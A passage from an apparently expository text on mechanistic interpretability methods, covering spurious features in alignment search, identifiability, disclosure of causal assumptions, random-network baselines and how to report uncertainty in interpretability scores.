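Linear maps can also find a variable that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but connects to nothing. In an invented version with two coordinates, the first is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and nothing reads it. The second is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and it alone determines whether the model writes "is" or "are". "The man" is then $(-3, -1)$ and "the woman" is $(3, -1)$. Patching the direction $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the woman's run into the man's gives

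$$(-3, -1) + \big[(6, 0) \cdot d\big]\, d = (-3, -1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2).$$

The second coordinate is now positive, so the model outputs "are". The reverse patch gives $(0, -4)$ and "is". On these pairs the verb's number follows the subject's gender, although the model never uses gender to choose a verb. Unlike the dormant pathway in the earlier example, the coordinate that sets the verb here is one the model uses in ordinary runs.

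This false algorithm is easy to expose because it predicts "are" after "the woman", where the unpatched model outputs "is". It would be harder to detect a false algorithm that also matched the model's ordinary outputs. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search with linear maps found such spurious features in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The paper concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful.

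A map has less room to produce a spurious match when the module is small. The cache gate reduces the stream to one number, and a rotation of a single number can only keep or flip its sign. A claim about that number therefore largely avoids both problems, as long as the researcher doesn't use a more flexible map. Both problems remain for a claim that the layers below the gate maintain a flag, because the search then covers all 4,096 dimensions of the stream.

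### Claims and the assumptions behind them

A study should therefore say which alternatives its evidence can rule out. In a 2026 ICML position paper, Joshi and colleagues use the term *equivalence class* for the set of hypotheses that no available interaction with the model can tell apart. They compare it to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of evidence if it has the same value under every hypothesis left in the class.

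They apply this to several common results.

| Result | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more |
|---|---|---|
| A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations from few features | This set of directions describes the data compactly | These are the model's own features |
| A written description predicts when a feature is active | The description separates active from inactive contexts | The feature represents that concept in the model's computation |
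| Removing a circuit changes the output on test prompts | This removal has this effect on these prompts | This is *the* circuit for the behaviour |
| Adding a direction shifts the output reliably | The direction can be used to control the output | The model uses the direction as a variable for the concept |

The last row applies to many studies of adapters and experts. For example, steering towards Ternovtsii and Bilak's time-word expert makes time words more likely, so the expert can be used to control the model's output. Before concluding that the model uses the expert as a variable for time, Joshi and colleagues would want the effect to carry over to other kinds of text, leave other behaviours unaffected and combine predictably with other changes.

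Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers often report a good score instead of their identification assumptions, although the score doesn't test them. These assumptions are the conditions that must hold for a result to support a causal claim. For example, a patching experiment can show that a particular circuit produces a behaviour only if the circuit includes every relevant pathway, the patch doesn't activate a dormant one, and the chosen score measures the behaviour of interest. Lin and Liu want papers to state whether a claim is causal, number its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed.

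Lin and Liu's evidence comes from two audits. In one, a single coder read 10 papers, chosen to cover four kinds of method. None had a section on identification assumptions, six discussed such assumptions in part, and eight treated a score as causal support at least partly in place of them. In the other audit, two coders classified 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and publication details. They could not have seen a section in the body of a paper, so the design nearly guaranteed the result Lin and Liu emphasise, that none of the 30 had a dedicated section. The coders also agreed only weakly on how much each paper disclosed, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The 10 full readings are better evidence, but the sample is too small and too deliberately chosen to show how common the problem is.

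A plausible score can be unrelated to causal importance, so the case for disclosure doesn't depend on the counts. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) measured how well the features of a sparse autoencoder overlapped with a model's activations and how much the output changed when the experimenters removed them. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if there were no relationship. The correlation averaged 0.08 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.18 across datasets.

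Lin and Liu answer that researchers who see their work as engineering can avoid the requirement by not making causal claims. A more serious risk is that authors will paste in standard paragraphs, and Lin and Liu leave it to reviewers to tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones. A useful disclosure for the cache gate would be quite specific, for example that the comparison with a random quarter of the entries assumes the random selection doesn't disrupt the model in some unrelated way, and that measuring accuracy on ordinary prose under both selections would test this.

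### When several explanations are good enough

Some researchers doubt that finding a unique explanation is worth this much effort. Joshi and colleagues describe a pragmatic position, proposed by Nanda and colleagues in 2025, that judges interpretability by its success on tasks chosen to stand in for an ultimate goal. On this view, if a description of a module lets engineers predict or steer it, a rival description is harmless. Mueller and colleagues similarly make the criteria depend on the purpose. Someone editing a model needs to find a small part they can change to get the right effect with few side effects, and may not need to understand that part at all.

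Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail on the real goal. They cite evidence that probes built on sparse autoencoder features fail when the data changes, and argue that the training data did not determine which features should carry over.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Joshi and colleagues also accept that different tasks need different degrees of uniqueness. A classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary works equally well if somebody rotates or stretches the coordinates. Steering may need only the right subspace for a group of related concepts, while editing a single fact requires the individual coordinates. So an explanation is good enough for a purpose if all the explanations that fit the evidence lead to the same answer to the question. An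 engineer who wants to know if the gate will keep variable names in ordinary Python files doesn't need to know whether it follows a flag or counts brackets, since it will keep them under either algorithm. The difference becomes relevant if users start putting poems inside code blocks. The weakness of the pragmatic view is that somebody has to foresee such cases, and people may miss them if they haven't thought of the rival explanation.

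### Networks that have learned nothing

A researcher can often rule out rival explanations without listing them by applying the whole method to a case where the proposed explanation must be false, such as an untrained network. Because alignment reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights, the same score on a trained model would be no evidence that training had produced the algorithm. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* applied the same logic to probes, using random labels instead of random weights.

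Automated descriptions have this problem too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights and found that the standard scores did not separate them from trained ones. A random network still turns the same token into similar vectors, so a feature can respond to one word wherever it appears, and a language model will easily describe such a feature and predict when it is active. A high score can therefore come from structure in the text, so the score alone doesn't establish that the model learned anything, although the features of trained models may still be meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead compares trained autoencoders with random baselines.

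The right control depends on which part of the model is claimed to have learned something. For a claim about the cache gate, a researcher can replace $w$ with a random vector and adjust $b$ so that the gate still keeps one token in four. This is the counterpart of a frozen random router. It leaves the large model intact, so it can't show whether the stream's structure comes from training. Testing that would require a random version of the whole transformer, as with the Pythia models.

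### New inputs and repeated runs

Held-out inputs help rule out a rival explanation only if they differ from the training inputs in a way that matters to that explanation. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences made from familiar names, but accuracy was low when the names had not appeared in the maps' training data. A map that had found a variable for the order of the names should work whichever names are used. The failure is good evidence against those maps, but the model may still have such a variable, and a different map might find it. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalisation and prediction are the most fruitful way to approach the question of which maps to allow.

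A score also needs an estimate of its uncertainty, and the appropriate estimate depends on the claim. Suppose 180 of 200 swaps on the trained gate turn out as the flag algorithm predicts. The accuracy is 90%, and the 95% interval is

$$0.90 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{200}} \approx 0.90 \pm 0.04 .$$

That is enough for a claim about this gate on this kind of text. To claim that training *tends to produce* gates that follow a flag, we need to test several gates, each trained from a different random start. Suppose five of them score 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.62. The mean is 0.85, but the usual 95% interval for the mean extends from 0.69 to just above 1, and accuracy can't exceed 1. Five runs with one outlier are too few for a reliable average, even if we test 20,000 swaps on each gate. Listing all five scores is more informative, and the gate that scored 0.62 should be examined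 further because it may have learned a different algorithm.

A retrained module may also implement the same algorithm differently (multiple realisability). If the researcher retrained only the gate, the residual stream is unchanged and she can test the same flag direction each time. If she retrained the whole model, she has to find the flag direction again in each model before comparing them, because different models may store the flag in different directions.

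The search for an alignment also starts from random values, which adds further variation. In the vector-pair task, Sutter and colleagues ran each search 10 times and reported both the best accuracy and the mean with a 95% interval. The best accuracy is the right figure for their argument because they only have to show that one successful map exists, but it would overstate how well an algorithm typically fits. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A study that reports the best of 10 searches on a trained model should therefore compare it with the best of 10 on an untrained one.
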